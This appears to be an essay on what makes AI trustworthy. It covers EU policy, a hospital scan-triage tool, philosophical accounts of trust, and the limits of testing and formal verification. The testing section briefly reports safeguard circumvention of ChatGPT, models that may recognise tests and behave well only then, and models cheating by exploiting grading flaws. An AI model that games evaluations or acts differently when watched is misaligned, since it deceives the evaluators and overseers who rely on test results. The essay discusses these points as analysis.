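# Human judgement, organisational capacity and technical measures as sources of trustworthy AI

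## What is in dispute when people ask what makes AI trustworthy?

Trustworthy AI usually means artificial intelligence that people have good reason to rely on. The term appears in government strategies, company policies and a large research literature, and it reflects a practical worry. Doctors use software to help read scans, banks use it to decide on loans, and employers use it to screen job candidates. The results affect patients, borrowers and candidates, hardly any of whom could inspect the software even if given access.

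People disagree about what would justify relying on AI. Some emphasise technical measures, which are methods applied to a system or its outputs, such as tests, mathematical proofs, explanations of how an output was produced, and automated monitoring. Others emphasise human judgement, the ability to decide well in a particular case where no rule settles the answer, and the organisations that give people the staff, time, authority and information to exercise it. Few people accept only one of these answers, but a hospital with a fixed budget still has to decide whether to spend its next pound on testing software or on doctors' time.

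### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work, with no moral expectation of it. A commuter relies on her alarm clock. If the battery dies she is late and annoyed, but the clock has not wronged her. Trust adds the expectation that the other party will meet an obligation or a commitment. Parents trust a babysitter in this sense, and if the babysitter goes out for the evening and leaves the children alone, the parents will feel betrayed, with good reason. (Since a clock owes nobody anything, some philosophers object to the phrase "trustworthy AI" altogether and would keep the word for the people behind the machine.)

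Trustworthiness is whatever makes a person or system deserve trust or reliance, whether or not anyone trusts them. An honest mechanic is trustworthy even if an old rumour keeps the whole town away. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well a system performs on the task at hand. On this view, more trust is an improvement only if the system's performance justifies it. A driver has calibrated trust if she follows her satnav on the motorway but ignores it on a new housing estate that the map does not yet cover.

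*The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper that grew out of a discussion among institute leaders at George Washington University, notes that policymakers have settled on "trustworthy AI" as a goal without agreeing on what it means. It attributes the disagreement to four worldviews whose holders each understand "trust" differently. If that is right, definitions alone will not end the disagreement, but they can help people see what they disagree about.

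### How the phrase became European policy

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group's work, describes it in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission sought ethicists, engineers and lawyers, among others, and chose 52 experts from 28 countries. Several governments and private bodies had already published ethical principles for AI. The group's job was to turn such principles into steps that a developer (the organisation that builds a system) or a deployer (the organisation that puts it to use) could take. It published draft guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and issued the final version on 8 April 2019. The guidelines were voluntary, but the Commission declared its support for them the same day, and the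 EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to them.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) call for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and supervise the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable, reproducible and secure, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
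3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and controls its quality and who has access to it.
4. Transparency: people can trace and understand decisions, and they know that they are dealing with a machine and what its limits are.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people, including future generations, and does not damage the environment.
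7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, someone answers for its results, and people whom it harms can get redress.

Engineers can measure much of the second requirement in a laboratory, but the seventh depends on an organisation, because no software feature can give an injured patient redress. The experts seem to have moved partly towards this view. In the draft they asked for systems that were "technically robust and reliable", and in the final version they extended robustness to include the social environment.

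The guidelines then recommend technical and non-technical methods. Inside Privacy's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* lists the technical ones, which include architectures for trustworthy AI (building limits on behaviour into the system's design), ethics and the rule of law "by design", explanation methods, and testing and validation. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) gives a fair idea of the non-technical ones: codes of conduct, training for managers, developers and users, a set process for accountability, the involvement of people with a stake in the system, and diverse design teams. In the draft, the experts also said that trust in AI includes trust in the technology, the laws that govern it, and the way businesses and public bodies run it. They ranked neither kind of method above the other,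 which is reasonable in a document for everyone who builds or uses AI but gives little help to an organisation that cannot afford everything on both lists.

### A hospital buys a tool

A hospital whose radiologists have more scans than they can read promptly may buy software to flag the urgent ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes such a tool in use at a large academic health system. It looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. The condition kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of those treated, so the order in which doctors read the scans can matter a good deal.

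The developer trained the software on more than 15,000 scans that experts had marked up. The software checks each new scan as it joins the queue and outputs yes or no. A scan flagged yes moves to the top of the queue with a bright orange alert and a preview image, on which a heat map covers the suspicious region. The rest get a grey marker and no priority. A radiologist makes the diagnosis either way, so a false alarm takes up the radiologist's attention and makes other patients wait. A missed clot is worse, because that patient stays in line while flagged patients move ahead, and the radiologist who finally opens the scan may find the grey marker reassuring.

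### The case for technical measures

People are inconsistent, slow and self-interested, the argument goes, so trust should rest on properties that someone can measure or prove.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found evidence of this inconsistency when they followed 389 radiologists across 117,063 scans. Some rejected half of the clots that the tool flagged, others accepted nearly all of them, and wide differences remained after five years of use. The figures do not show which radiologists were right, and some may have seen harder cases than others. Even so, a patient might reasonably dislike the response to an alert depending on which radiologist is on shift.

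*Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a 2026 evaluation in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), concerns qXR, a program that can assess a chest X-ray within 30 seconds. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) report a trial of the same program in England in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. On days when the software did not reorder the queue, the median wait for an X-ray report was 47 hours. Most of that time was presumably spent in the queue rather than on reading the X-ray, but it still delayed the patient's result.

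Software can also read scans more accurately than radiologists. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, from 2023, covers 3,316 patients with suspected lung clots. A careful second reading found clots in 717 of them. The radiologists on duty had missed 60 of these cases, while the algorithm missed 23. The algorithm also raised fewer false alarms, 2 compared with 9.

Self-interest can obviously bias people's judgements of an AI system that reads medical scans. The vendor wants to sell it, and the manager who signed the contract wants the purchase to look wise. If neither of them chose the test scans, the system's error rate on those scans doesn't depend on who stands to gain. Someone who bases trust on such measurements can still see value in human judgement, treating the radiologist as part of the system and asking for his error rate too.

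### The case for judgement

The reply is that someone must choose the measures, interpret them and act on them. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a 2026 study at three centres, shows how much hangs on the choosing:

| Reader | Missed clots | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 7 | 36 | 43 |
| Radiologists alone | 17 | 12 | 29 |
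| Radiologists with software | 2 | 5 | 7 |

In the first two rows, the radiologists made fewer errors in total, but the software missed fewer clots. Which of them deserves more trust depends on how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra clot found. Further testing can't settle that, so someone who knows how missed clots and needless treatment affect patients has to decide. In the 2023 study the software raised fewer false alarms than the radiologists, but here it raised three times as many as they did. A buyer with both papers must also judge which set of patients, and which product, resembles her own.

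Choosing what to flag is also a judgement. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), developers of published systems for ranking X-rays have typically relied on expert clinical judgement and have flagged only a limited set of findings.

Kaminski, Düwell and Richter put forward the most ambitious version of the position in a chapter of *Trust, Responsibility, and Digital Governance*, the 2026 volume by Bücker, Düwell and colleagues. They observe that most writers on the subject ask whether a system has the right properties, such as fairness or reliability. But finding out requires a rough understanding of how the system works and how that affects the values at stake. Reasonable trust therefore depends on people and organisations that can make that assessment, and they doubt that this capacity always exists.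 They ask, for example, whether medical staff have the time and knowledge to question a recommendation and, if necessary, reject it.

A more popular version appeared in June 2026 in the World Economic Forum opinion piece *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*. Its author writes that a bank can buy a better model next quarter, but cannot so easily buy the insight of the manager who questions the model. She cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine of ten such cases. This impressive success rate covers only the cases where the radiologists disagreed with the tool, not the wrong outputs they accepted. She acknowledges the danger of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong.

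The same doubt applies to the hospital data. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged in its first year, and 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the drop may mean that radiologists learned when the tool was right, which would be calibrated trust, or that they simply began to defer to it.

### Three meanings of "depends on"

The claims "trustworthy AI depends on good testing" and "trustworthy AI depends on good judgement" may be compatible, because "depends on" can refer to what trustworthiness consists in, what brings it about, or what gives evidence of it. A bridge's safety, for example, consists in its ability to carry the traffic. Competent engineers and an honest builder brought that about. An inspection certificate gives drivers evidence of it, but losing the certificate would not weaken the bridge.

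The same questions apply to the hospital's tool. Its trustworthiness might consist in finding clots among this hospital's patients with few false alarms, or trustworthiness might belong to the hospital and consist in having staff who are competent and take their duty to patients seriously. The experts who marked up the training scans and the engineers who tested the software both helped bring it about. Published test results, an audit (an examination by an outsider against stated criteria) or the hospital's record of admitting mistakes might give a patient reason to believe in it.

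A person can consistently take the technical position on one of these questions and the human position on another. An engineer might say that the tool's trustworthiness is just its error rate, that expert judgement produced that error rate, and that an independent test is the best evidence of it. A patients' advocate might say that trustworthiness lies with the doctors, since only they owe the patient anything, and still want automated monitoring to keep them up to standard.

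The 2019 guidelines contain all three claims, though the experts did not label them. The seven requirements describe a trustworthy system, the methods are meant to produce one, and an assessment list, which became a self-assessment checklist in July 2020, helps an organisation verify the result. The categories overlap in places, since auditability, for instance, is a way of getting evidence but is part of the accountability requirement.

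Some quick arguments fail once the claims are separated. Expert judgement went into the training data, but that does not mean the tool's trustworthiness consists in judgement, just as a bridge's strength does not consist in its builders' diligence. Likewise, a test may be the best available evidence of trustworthiness, but passing it is not the same as being trustworthy, since a tool can pass on one hospital's scans and fail on another's. Kaminski, Düwell and Richter's thesis is about when trust is reasonable. On their view, hospital staff would lack good grounds for trusting a tool that nobody there could assess, even if it were highly accurate.

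### Who has to be right for one patient

For a patient with a clot to be well served, a surprising number of people must get something right.

| Who | What they have to be right about |
|---|---|
| Developer | Which scans to train on, and whether the experts marked them up correctly |
| Testers | Whether the test scans resemble those the hospital will see |
| Hospital's buyers | Which findings count as urgent, how many false alarms are tolerable, and whether slow reading is the hospital's real problem |
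| Radiologist on duty | Whether this flag is correct, and whether an unflagged scan needs a harder look |
| Managers | Whether enough staff and appointments exist to act on a faster report |
| Treating doctor | What the report means for this patient |
| Whoever monitors the tool | Whether its performance has slipped, and when to switch it off |

Accuracy in the first rows does not make up for a mistake in a later one. Woznitza and colleagues' trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays at five NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals in England. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious X-rays forward for immediate reporting. The median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34.1. The median time to a CT scan, the more detailed image that normally comes next, was 53 days with or without the reordering. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days against 46, a gap that chance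 could easily explain. The researchers suspect that the saving was too small to matter, perhaps because the hospitals had little capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests.

Members of the same team had earlier tried changing the routine itself. Radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, reported on the images immediately and, where necessary, sent patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. This result is based on only 49 cancers, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

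## Can a machine be trustworthy, or only the people behind it?

Suppose a hospital's software misses a patient's blood clot and she is seriously harmed. She can reasonably be angry with the hospital, and perhaps with the company that sold it the software. Anger at the software itself would be harder to make sense of, and some philosophers conclude that she relied on the software without trusting it, and trusted the people who deployed it.

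Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group that wrote the European guidelines, put this view bluntly in 2019. He wrote that the guiding idea of trustworthy AI was "conceptual nonsense", since only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) quote him in *Keep trusting!* and disagree with him, but they admit that the point matters a good deal, because the EU's AI legislation builds on the guidelines, which are themselves based on the phrase "trustworthy AI".

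### The category argument

The argument starts from the distinction between trust and reliance, which the philosopher Annette Baier drew in 1986. In her best-known example, as retold in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023), Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours in Königsberg could plan part of their day around it. They relied on Kant without trusting him. If he had skipped his walk one day, they might have missed an appointment, but he would not have wronged them. For Baier, someone who trusts also counts on the other person's goodwill, which is why trust can be betrayed.

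Zanotti and colleagues set out the rest of the argument in roughly this form:

1. Something can be trustworthy only if it has the right motives, bears goodwill towards the person who trusts it, or keeps to moral obligations towards that person.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. AI systems therefore cannot be trustworthy.

If this is right, AI systems can't be untrustworthy either. A con man is untrustworthy because he could have been honest. On this view, a program that reads scans has no such choice, so calling it trustworthy or untrustworthy would be a category mistake.

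Ryan (2020) defends the argument at length in *In AI We Trust*. He identifies five possible elements of trust: confidence that the other party will do something, a belief that they are competent to do it, vulnerability if they don't, the possibility of betrayal, and a belief about their motive. The first three can apply to a patient who relies on software, since she may feel confident in it, have good reason to think it accurate, and suffer badly if it fails. Ryan's case therefore depends on betrayal and motive.

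Some theorists hold what Ryan calls the rational account, in which trusting someone simply means predicting that they will do what we are counting on them to do. AI easily meets this standard. Ryan argues that this describes reliance rather than trust, and borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal trouble. The women can predict his behaviour, but they would be foolish to trust him. People also sometimes trust others despite their record, as when enemies sign a peace treaty after years of breaking earlier ones.

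A machine can't meet the conditions for trust in the other accounts. On the affective account, the trusted person is moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. Ryan says that a program can imitate this but that nothing matters to it. On the normative account, people expect the trusted party to do what it ought to do, and can blame it if it doesn't. Ryan discusses a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani in which a robot chauffeur refuses to drive through a red light, although the owner's wife urgently needs to get to a hospital. The owner feels let down. Tavani is more open than Ryan to the idea of trusting machines, but even he concedes that it would be unfair to call this "betrayal", because the robot's programming left it no alternative.

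Ryan also fears that calling a self-driving car trustworthy would help its manufacturer avoid the blame for a crash caused by faulty software. He finds it absurd to apply to such a crash some writers' argument that nobody controls a learning system well enough to be responsible for what it does. He would rather speak of "reliable AI" and ask the organisations that use it to be trustworthy.

### How good is the argument?

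The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The claim that AI systems lack motives and obligations looks fairly secure for now. Ryan wrote about narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and today's general-purpose chatbots no longer fit that description. But being able to draft a contract as well as read a scan does not by itself give a program feelings or make it answerable for what it does. Zanotti and colleagues regard machines with intentions, consciousness and free will as conjecture, and leave them aside.

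The claim about what trust requires is more doubtful, and it creates a problem for anyone who wants to redirect trust towards organisations. If only a being with feelings can be trustworthy, neither a hospital nor its software can be, and a patient can trust only the individuals who work there. Ryan knows that some philosophers think an organisation can have commitments of its own, while others think trusting an organisation means trusting everyone in it. He believes his argument works either way.

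It works better, I would suggest to anyone designing policy, with answerability than with feelings.

His own examples support this. People who sell on eBay rely on its algorithms but trust the company to deal with fraudsters. An airline passenger can resent the airline for bad service without resenting any of the crew. Companies can apologise, pay compensation and change how they work, and a court can make them do so. A company does not need feelings to do these things, but software cannot do any of them on its own account.

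### Obligations without feelings

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that a machine can be trustworthy without having a mind. They think a self-driving car can plainly be more or less trustworthy, and that nobody would change their assessment of one on learning that it has no goodwill. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. It comes in degrees, and the context determines which obligations count and how strong the disposition must be. For example, a babysitter's trustworthiness depends on whether she watches and feeds the children, and probably not on whether she pays her parking fines.

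Machines get their obligations from their functions. A heart should pump blood, and one that doesn't is malfunctioning but not morally at fault. Artefacts can acquire functions in two ways. A knife gets its design function from its designer's intentions. It also has an etiological function, which comes from its history. Knives have helped people by cutting things, and that is partly why people still make them. Where the two functions conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological one.

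An account of a program's obligations needs to consider its history as well as its design, because designs can be bad. Suppose a cancer-detection program is designed in a way that makes it crash whenever it meets a common kind of tumour. Judged by its design alone, the program works perfectly when it crashes. But such programs exist because they find tumours, so this one fails its obligations.

The account also explains why a given property belongs on the list, which the European guidelines do not. A credit-scoring system plausibly has an obligation to be explainable, because rejected borrowers need to know how to improve their credit scores. Patients might learn little from an explanation of a complicated diagnostic program, so the program could be trustworthy without one. *Beyond the algorithm*, a later paper on trust in networks of people and machines, approves of the account's view that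 goodwill strengthens trustworthiness but is not essential to it.

Critics think the account misclassifies too many systems. In *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to four of these critics, Kelp and Simion (2024) discuss YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. If it did this superbly while spreading conspiracy theories, it would still count as highly trustworthy under the account. Kelp and Simion could avoid this by counting only functions that involve representing the world correctly, such as identifying tumours. But then AlphaCode, which writes useful computer code, and many other systems could not qualify as trustworthy however well they worked.

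Kelp and Simion keep the wider range of functions, and so accept that YouTube's system is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, much as a gangster who promptly carries out the boss's killings is a trustworthy gang member. In their view, moral norms govern whether and how people should use such a system, but don't affect how trustworthy it is.

This account is consistent, but it leaves out much of what people wanted "trustworthy" to mean. A viewer who asks whether she can trust YouTube's recommendations wants to know whether depending on them is good for her. If hospitals kept buying a scan-sorting tool because it cuts overtime, saving money could be its etiological function, and it could perform that function well while patients waited longer. Hospital managers would then have to decide whether anyone should use it, roughly as Ryan wanted.

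Another of the four critics, Choi, doubts that having a function creates an obligation. Kelp and Simion answer that a device only has to fulfil its function when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody installs violates no obligation. This clarifies when a machine falls short, but not whether it wrongs anyone by doing so. Kelp and Simion suspect that it might. In an example they take from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, a man brings extra sandwiches to work every day, and his colleagues can predict this but have no right to the sandwiches. AI systems, by contrast, are subject to norms, so people may be entitled to expect things of them and even to feel betrayed. But hearts are subject to norms of function too, and a man with heart failure has no complaint against his heart. A function gives people a useful standard for judging a machine, but it doesn't seem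 to give them a claim against it.

Kelp and Simion also make a practical argument. AI systems now diagnose some cancers much better than doctors do, and patients will suffer if they refuse to rely on a system they don't trust, so a theory of trustworthiness should allow machines to be trustworthy. Perhaps patients would refuse, but showing them the error rates might persuade them just as well as calling the system trustworthy. Even if believing that machines can be trustworthy helps patients, that is weak evidence that the belief is true.

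### Changing the word, or keeping two senses of it

People readily say that they trust Google Maps or don't trust the robot vacuum cleaner, and most people in experiments will readily rate how trustworthy an AI system is. Viehoff therefore treats the dispute over whether machines can be trustworthy as a problem in conceptual engineering, the practice of choosing a definition according to what people need the concept to do. He wants a concept of trust that distinguishes trust from reliance, explains things well, fits emotional responses such as feeling betrayed, and makes sense of distrust.

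Under several definitions of trust, machines can be trusted. Nguyen defines trust as relying on something without questioning it, so a climber can trust a rope or the ground. By this definition, the people of Königsberg did trust Kant once they had stopped thinking about whether he would appear. Nickel, writing about medical AI, says that people trust a system when they give it discretion over something they value and expect it to serve its proper purpose. If it fails, they blame the designer. This compromise is attractive because doctors can trust the tool while people remain responsible for it.

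Nguyen's definition would make "trustworthy AI" a strange goal for a hospital, which has good reason to want its radiologists to keep questioning the AI's output. A separate paper, also called *Trustworthy AI*, similarly argues that cultivating trust in AI encourages negligence about safety on one reading of "trust" and is an incoherent goal on another.

Viehoff concludes that either kind of definition would serve if everyone shared it and knew how they were using it. Real speakers don't, and he thinks supporters of the narrow definition have overlooked one of its drawbacks, which is that it rules out distrusting machines as well as trusting them. A nurse who says "I don't trust that alarm" doesn't mean that it has feelings. She could call it unreliable instead, but the YouTube viewer couldn't, because his complaint is that the system works very reliably for somebody else.

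Zanotti and colleagues would keep two notions, trust between persons and trust in AI, which share a core but have different conditions. "Trustworthy AI" would then draw attention to the ethical choices people make in designing and using a system, which the notion of reliability leaves out. This use of the phrase avoids the charge of nonsense because it doesn't attribute goodwill to a program. But a customer who reads "trustworthy" on a product may not know which sense the seller means, and the seller may prefer to leave that unclear.

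### Between a person and a thermometer

In *Trust in AI: A Unified Approach*, his chapter in the volume by Bücker and colleagues, Kaminski accepts that it is a category mistake to trust technology as one trusts a person. He argues that someone who reads his partner's diary and threatens her with penalties can predict her behaviour better, but has also shown that he doesn't trust her. Kaminski thinks that many who accept this argument go too far in replacing trust with reliability. They include supporters of computational reliabilism, who look to the conditions under which an algorithm's results are reliable.

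Reliability alone does not make a system trustworthy, since a chatbot can reliably deceive people. One answer is to widen the term "reliable", so that a fair system is one that reliably makes fair decisions and a secure one reliably protects data. But a success rate does not measure how bad the failures are. A records system could protect almost every patient and occasionally expose one to catastrophe. Engineers often weight failures by severity, but Kaminski points out that they would then have to argue about what makes an injustice severe, which no success rate can settle. He also sees some truth in the view that the system is reliable and its developers are trustworthy, but he finds it too simple, because the system itself makes the decision or keeps the intruder out, usually when no developer is watching.

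His alternative draws on how people talk about rules. Rules have no minds, but people still call them just, meaning that whoever made them aimed at justice and not merely that the results happen to be fair. Aristotle noticed that "healthy" applies primarily to bodies, and by extension to food because it keeps bodies healthy. Likewise, "trustworthy" applies primarily to people, and by extension to the systems they make in that spirit. People can judge a system this way without meeting its makers. A voter can see that electoral boundaries are unfair without knowing who drew them, and an engineer who finds careful defences against hackers can tell that somebody cared about security.

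Kaminski also explains why trustworthiness fits poorly on lists beside fairness and privacy. People who lose trust in a friend usually say that he lied or lacked the courage to stand up for them. Kaminski concludes that trustworthiness is the unity of the other virtues, and that the situation determines which of them matter.

Well-intentioned developers can still build bad tools, such as software that misses clots in patients unlike those in its training data. Kaminski agrees that only a system's decisions can finally show whether it is fair, and he treats reliable performance as necessary, which leaves it unclear how much the developers' intentions contribute to trustworthiness. Their intentions may be most useful as evidence, since a team that took care over the parts an inspector examined probably took care over the rest, and knowing the team's motives helps to distinguish a mistake from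 malice. Few users could carry out such an inspection, so Kaminski concludes that well-founded trust in AI requires trustworthy institutions to evaluate it.

### Trusting the institution, machine included

In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024) treat an AI system as spread across a larger organisation, with the model as only one part of the system. They want to avoid both restricting trustworthiness to full moral agents, which would make "trustworthy AI" nonsense, and defining it so broadly that it includes hammers.

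They therefore limit their account to systems that inform decisions about whether a person qualifies for a benefit or a burden, such as decisions about loans, welfare payments and bail. This limit excludes mere tools. It also makes moral sense, because an applicant for a loan has a stake in being assessed on the right grounds. A program that predicts the tides can hardly treat anyone unfairly, even when it is wrong.

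Purves and colleagues argue that a trustworthy system is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and publicly provides evidence of both. A bank's lending system, for example, would need to predict defaults accurately. It might also need to treat a payment missed while the borrower was in hospital differently from one the borrower ignored, and the bank would have to publish evidence that the system does both. Purves and colleagues use the same features to explain why fairness, accountability and transparency matter.

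The hospital's clot-finding tool is hard to classify because it detects something, like a thermometer, but also benefits one patient by moving them ahead of another. If another hospital used the same software only to double-check finished reports, it would look much more like a mere tool. This dependence on use is tolerable in an account of institutions, but it means that a vendor could not certify the software as trustworthy before knowing who would use it and how.

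The best argument for requiring public evidence that a system is trustworthy is probably that institutions with power over people owe them reasons. An honest mechanic can be trustworthy without proving it to the town, but a welfare office that made accurate and fair decisions in total secrecy would still owe its claimants an explanation.

Song, another of Kelp and Simion's four critics, argues that people can trust a network of humans and machines if the humans are trustworthy and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion reply that a network can treat a group unjustly, as in systemic racism, even when every part of it behaves well. Considering the institution as a whole also avoids this problem, because an institution that had to respond to the morally important facts would have to notice the injustice, whichever part produced it.

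### If the category argument succeeds

If this argument is right, the patient whose clot the software missed could not say that the software betrayed her. She might say that the hospital betrayed her if it had promised her careful treatment and then ignored warnings about the tool, or that the developer did if it had hidden poor test results. Even a careful hospital will miss some clots, so she may have nobody to blame. Neither organisation could excuse itself by saying that the machine decided, but the argument would not determine how a court should divide the blame between them.

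Deciding whether a machine can be trustworthy would settle little about how to spend money. *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (2024) agrees with Ryan that AI cannot be morally trustworthy, and even considers it unethical to develop AI with that aim. But Ryan turns to the trustworthiness of organisations, while the paper concludes that it is enough for systems to communicate how reliable they are. Read as advice on spending, Ryan's view favours the organisation and the paper's favours a technical feature.

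Suppose the hospital can afford either an independent test of the software on its own patients or another radiologist. The test would reveal a fault that makes the software miss eight clots a year, and the radiologist would catch twelve. If nothing else is at stake, the hospital should hire the radiologist, though it should pay for the test if the numbers were reversed. Proving that software cannot betray anyone would not change either number, so it should not affect the hospital's choice.

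Whether we place trust in people or machines does not determine which we should spend money on. Even if we place it in people, a doctor who took her duty to patients seriously would have reason to want the algorithm from the 2023 batch analysis, which missed fewer clots than the radiologists on duty, and to want someone to test it properly. And a machine that met all of Simion and Kelp's conditions for trustworthiness could not have created the CT appointments that patients in the English X-ray trial were waiting for.

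The choice of words could still affect the budget indirectly. If radiologists checked a tool less carefully because its label said "trustworthy", the hospital might have to spend more on supervision or remove the label. Ryan expects the word to make developers less accountable than they should be. Kelp and Simion expect patients to avoid good tools if they cannot trust them, and Viehoff expects people to lose a way of objecting to bad ones. Testing these predictions would require studies of doctors, patients and developers.

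## What do technical methods establish, and what do they leave to judgement?

A hospital considering paying for a test of its scan-reading software needs to know what it could learn from the test. Vendors may also offer a mathematical proof, an explanation of each result, or monitoring of the software in use. These methods can establish things that nobody could find out by good judgement alone, but they start from choices that people have already made, often without writing them down.

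### Testing

People test a system by giving it inputs whose right answers they already know and counting its mistakes. They don't need to understand how it works, so they can test a neural network with billions of internal settings in much the same way as they would test a thermometer.

A program that completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same figure.) A rate just below 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses.

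A thousand missed blood clots would matter far more than a thousand wrongly labelled holiday photos. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers may allow no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million in total if one failed.

Testers can easily claim slightly too much from a test with no failures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably less than one per million miles. But a car that averaged one failure per million miles would have a 37% chance of covering that distance without one. At 95% confidence, the testers could claim only that the rate is below three per million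 miles.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the system's real use. If the 3,000 scans came from 300 patients, each scanned ten times, the hospital would have closer to 300 independent trials, and the limit would be closer to 1% than 0.1%. Real use can also change after the trials. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may start driving more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. The cars' earlier safety record would then come from different driving conditions than the ones they face.

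Someone must also decide what to count. If a fifth of the 3,000 scans showed clots, the software had only 600 chances to miss one, and a perfect score would put the rate of missed clots below 0.5%, rather than 0.1%. A vendor could truthfully advertise "no errors in 3,000 scans", but a buyer worried about missed clots should ask how many of the patients had one and who decided which patients did, since the "right answers" in such a test are usually the opinions of other radiologists.

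Random trials are even less informative when somebody is trying to make the system fail. Developers therefore use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for inputs that produce harmful behaviour. Red-teamers can show that a weakness exists, but not that they have found every weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also worry that a system could detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. Some recent models do recognise tests, which undermines the calculation. Running more trials doesn't fix this, because good behaviour in a recognised test may be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

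A case from 2026 shows how much can depend on scoring. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. Models sometimes cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the program that marks their work. An evaluator could reasonably count such a run as a failure, because the model did not do the task, or exclude it, because it reveals little about whether the model could have done the task without cheating. She could even count it as a success if she wanted to measure what the model can get a marker to accept. In June 2026 METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and warned that the figures were not robust.

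The other case concerns SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, so some models scored lower than they should have. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would have raised their scores. Neither fault could have been detected from the scores alone, so someone had to suspect a problem with the benchmark and investigate.

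### Formal proof

Unlike a test, which covers a sample of cases, a proof covers every case its assumptions allow. To prove something about a program, engineers state precisely what it must do and construct a mathematical argument that it always does so. Another program, usually much smaller, can then check each step of the argument.

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach from ordinary software to AI. What they call "guaranteed safe AI" has three components, which are easiest to understand with a simple machine such as a hospital pump that drips a drug into a patient's vein:

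- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world around it. For the pump, it might describe how far the motor turns after each command and how much fluid this pushes into the patient.
- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, for example that the patient never receives more than 10 milligrams in an hour.
- The verifier produces a guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

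The guarantee may be only an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing time.

The main argument for this approach is that testers cannot try every input, and an attacker needs to find only one they missed. The danger grows as AI systems become more capable and meet situations nobody has seen before. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but after engineers developed a deeper theory, the figure fell below 0.4% per decade. Better steel and more frequent inspections presumably helped too, but it is hard to believe that more testing alone could have achieved this improvement.

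If a nurse loads the pump with a solution twice as strong as the one in the world model, the patient gets 20 milligrams an hour, and the proof remains valid. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this kind of problem and require the world model to cover every possible effect that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution where necessary. An engineer could probably do this for a pump by adding a range of drug strengths, but doing it for a chatbot that advises millions of people would be much harder. The specification is also hard to write, because there is no generally accepted mathematical definition of "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, and would ideally have society decide by collective deliberation which risks are acceptable.

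Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this moves the problem without solving it. Someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the world, and he would rather they spent the time working out directly what might go wrong. He is right that the assumptions remain, but moving the problem can be worthwhile if the assumptions are easier to check than the system. A hospital's engineers could check two pages of assumptions about a pump more reliably than its entire code. The objection is much stronger if the assumptions run to a million pages, or if nobody knows how to write them down.

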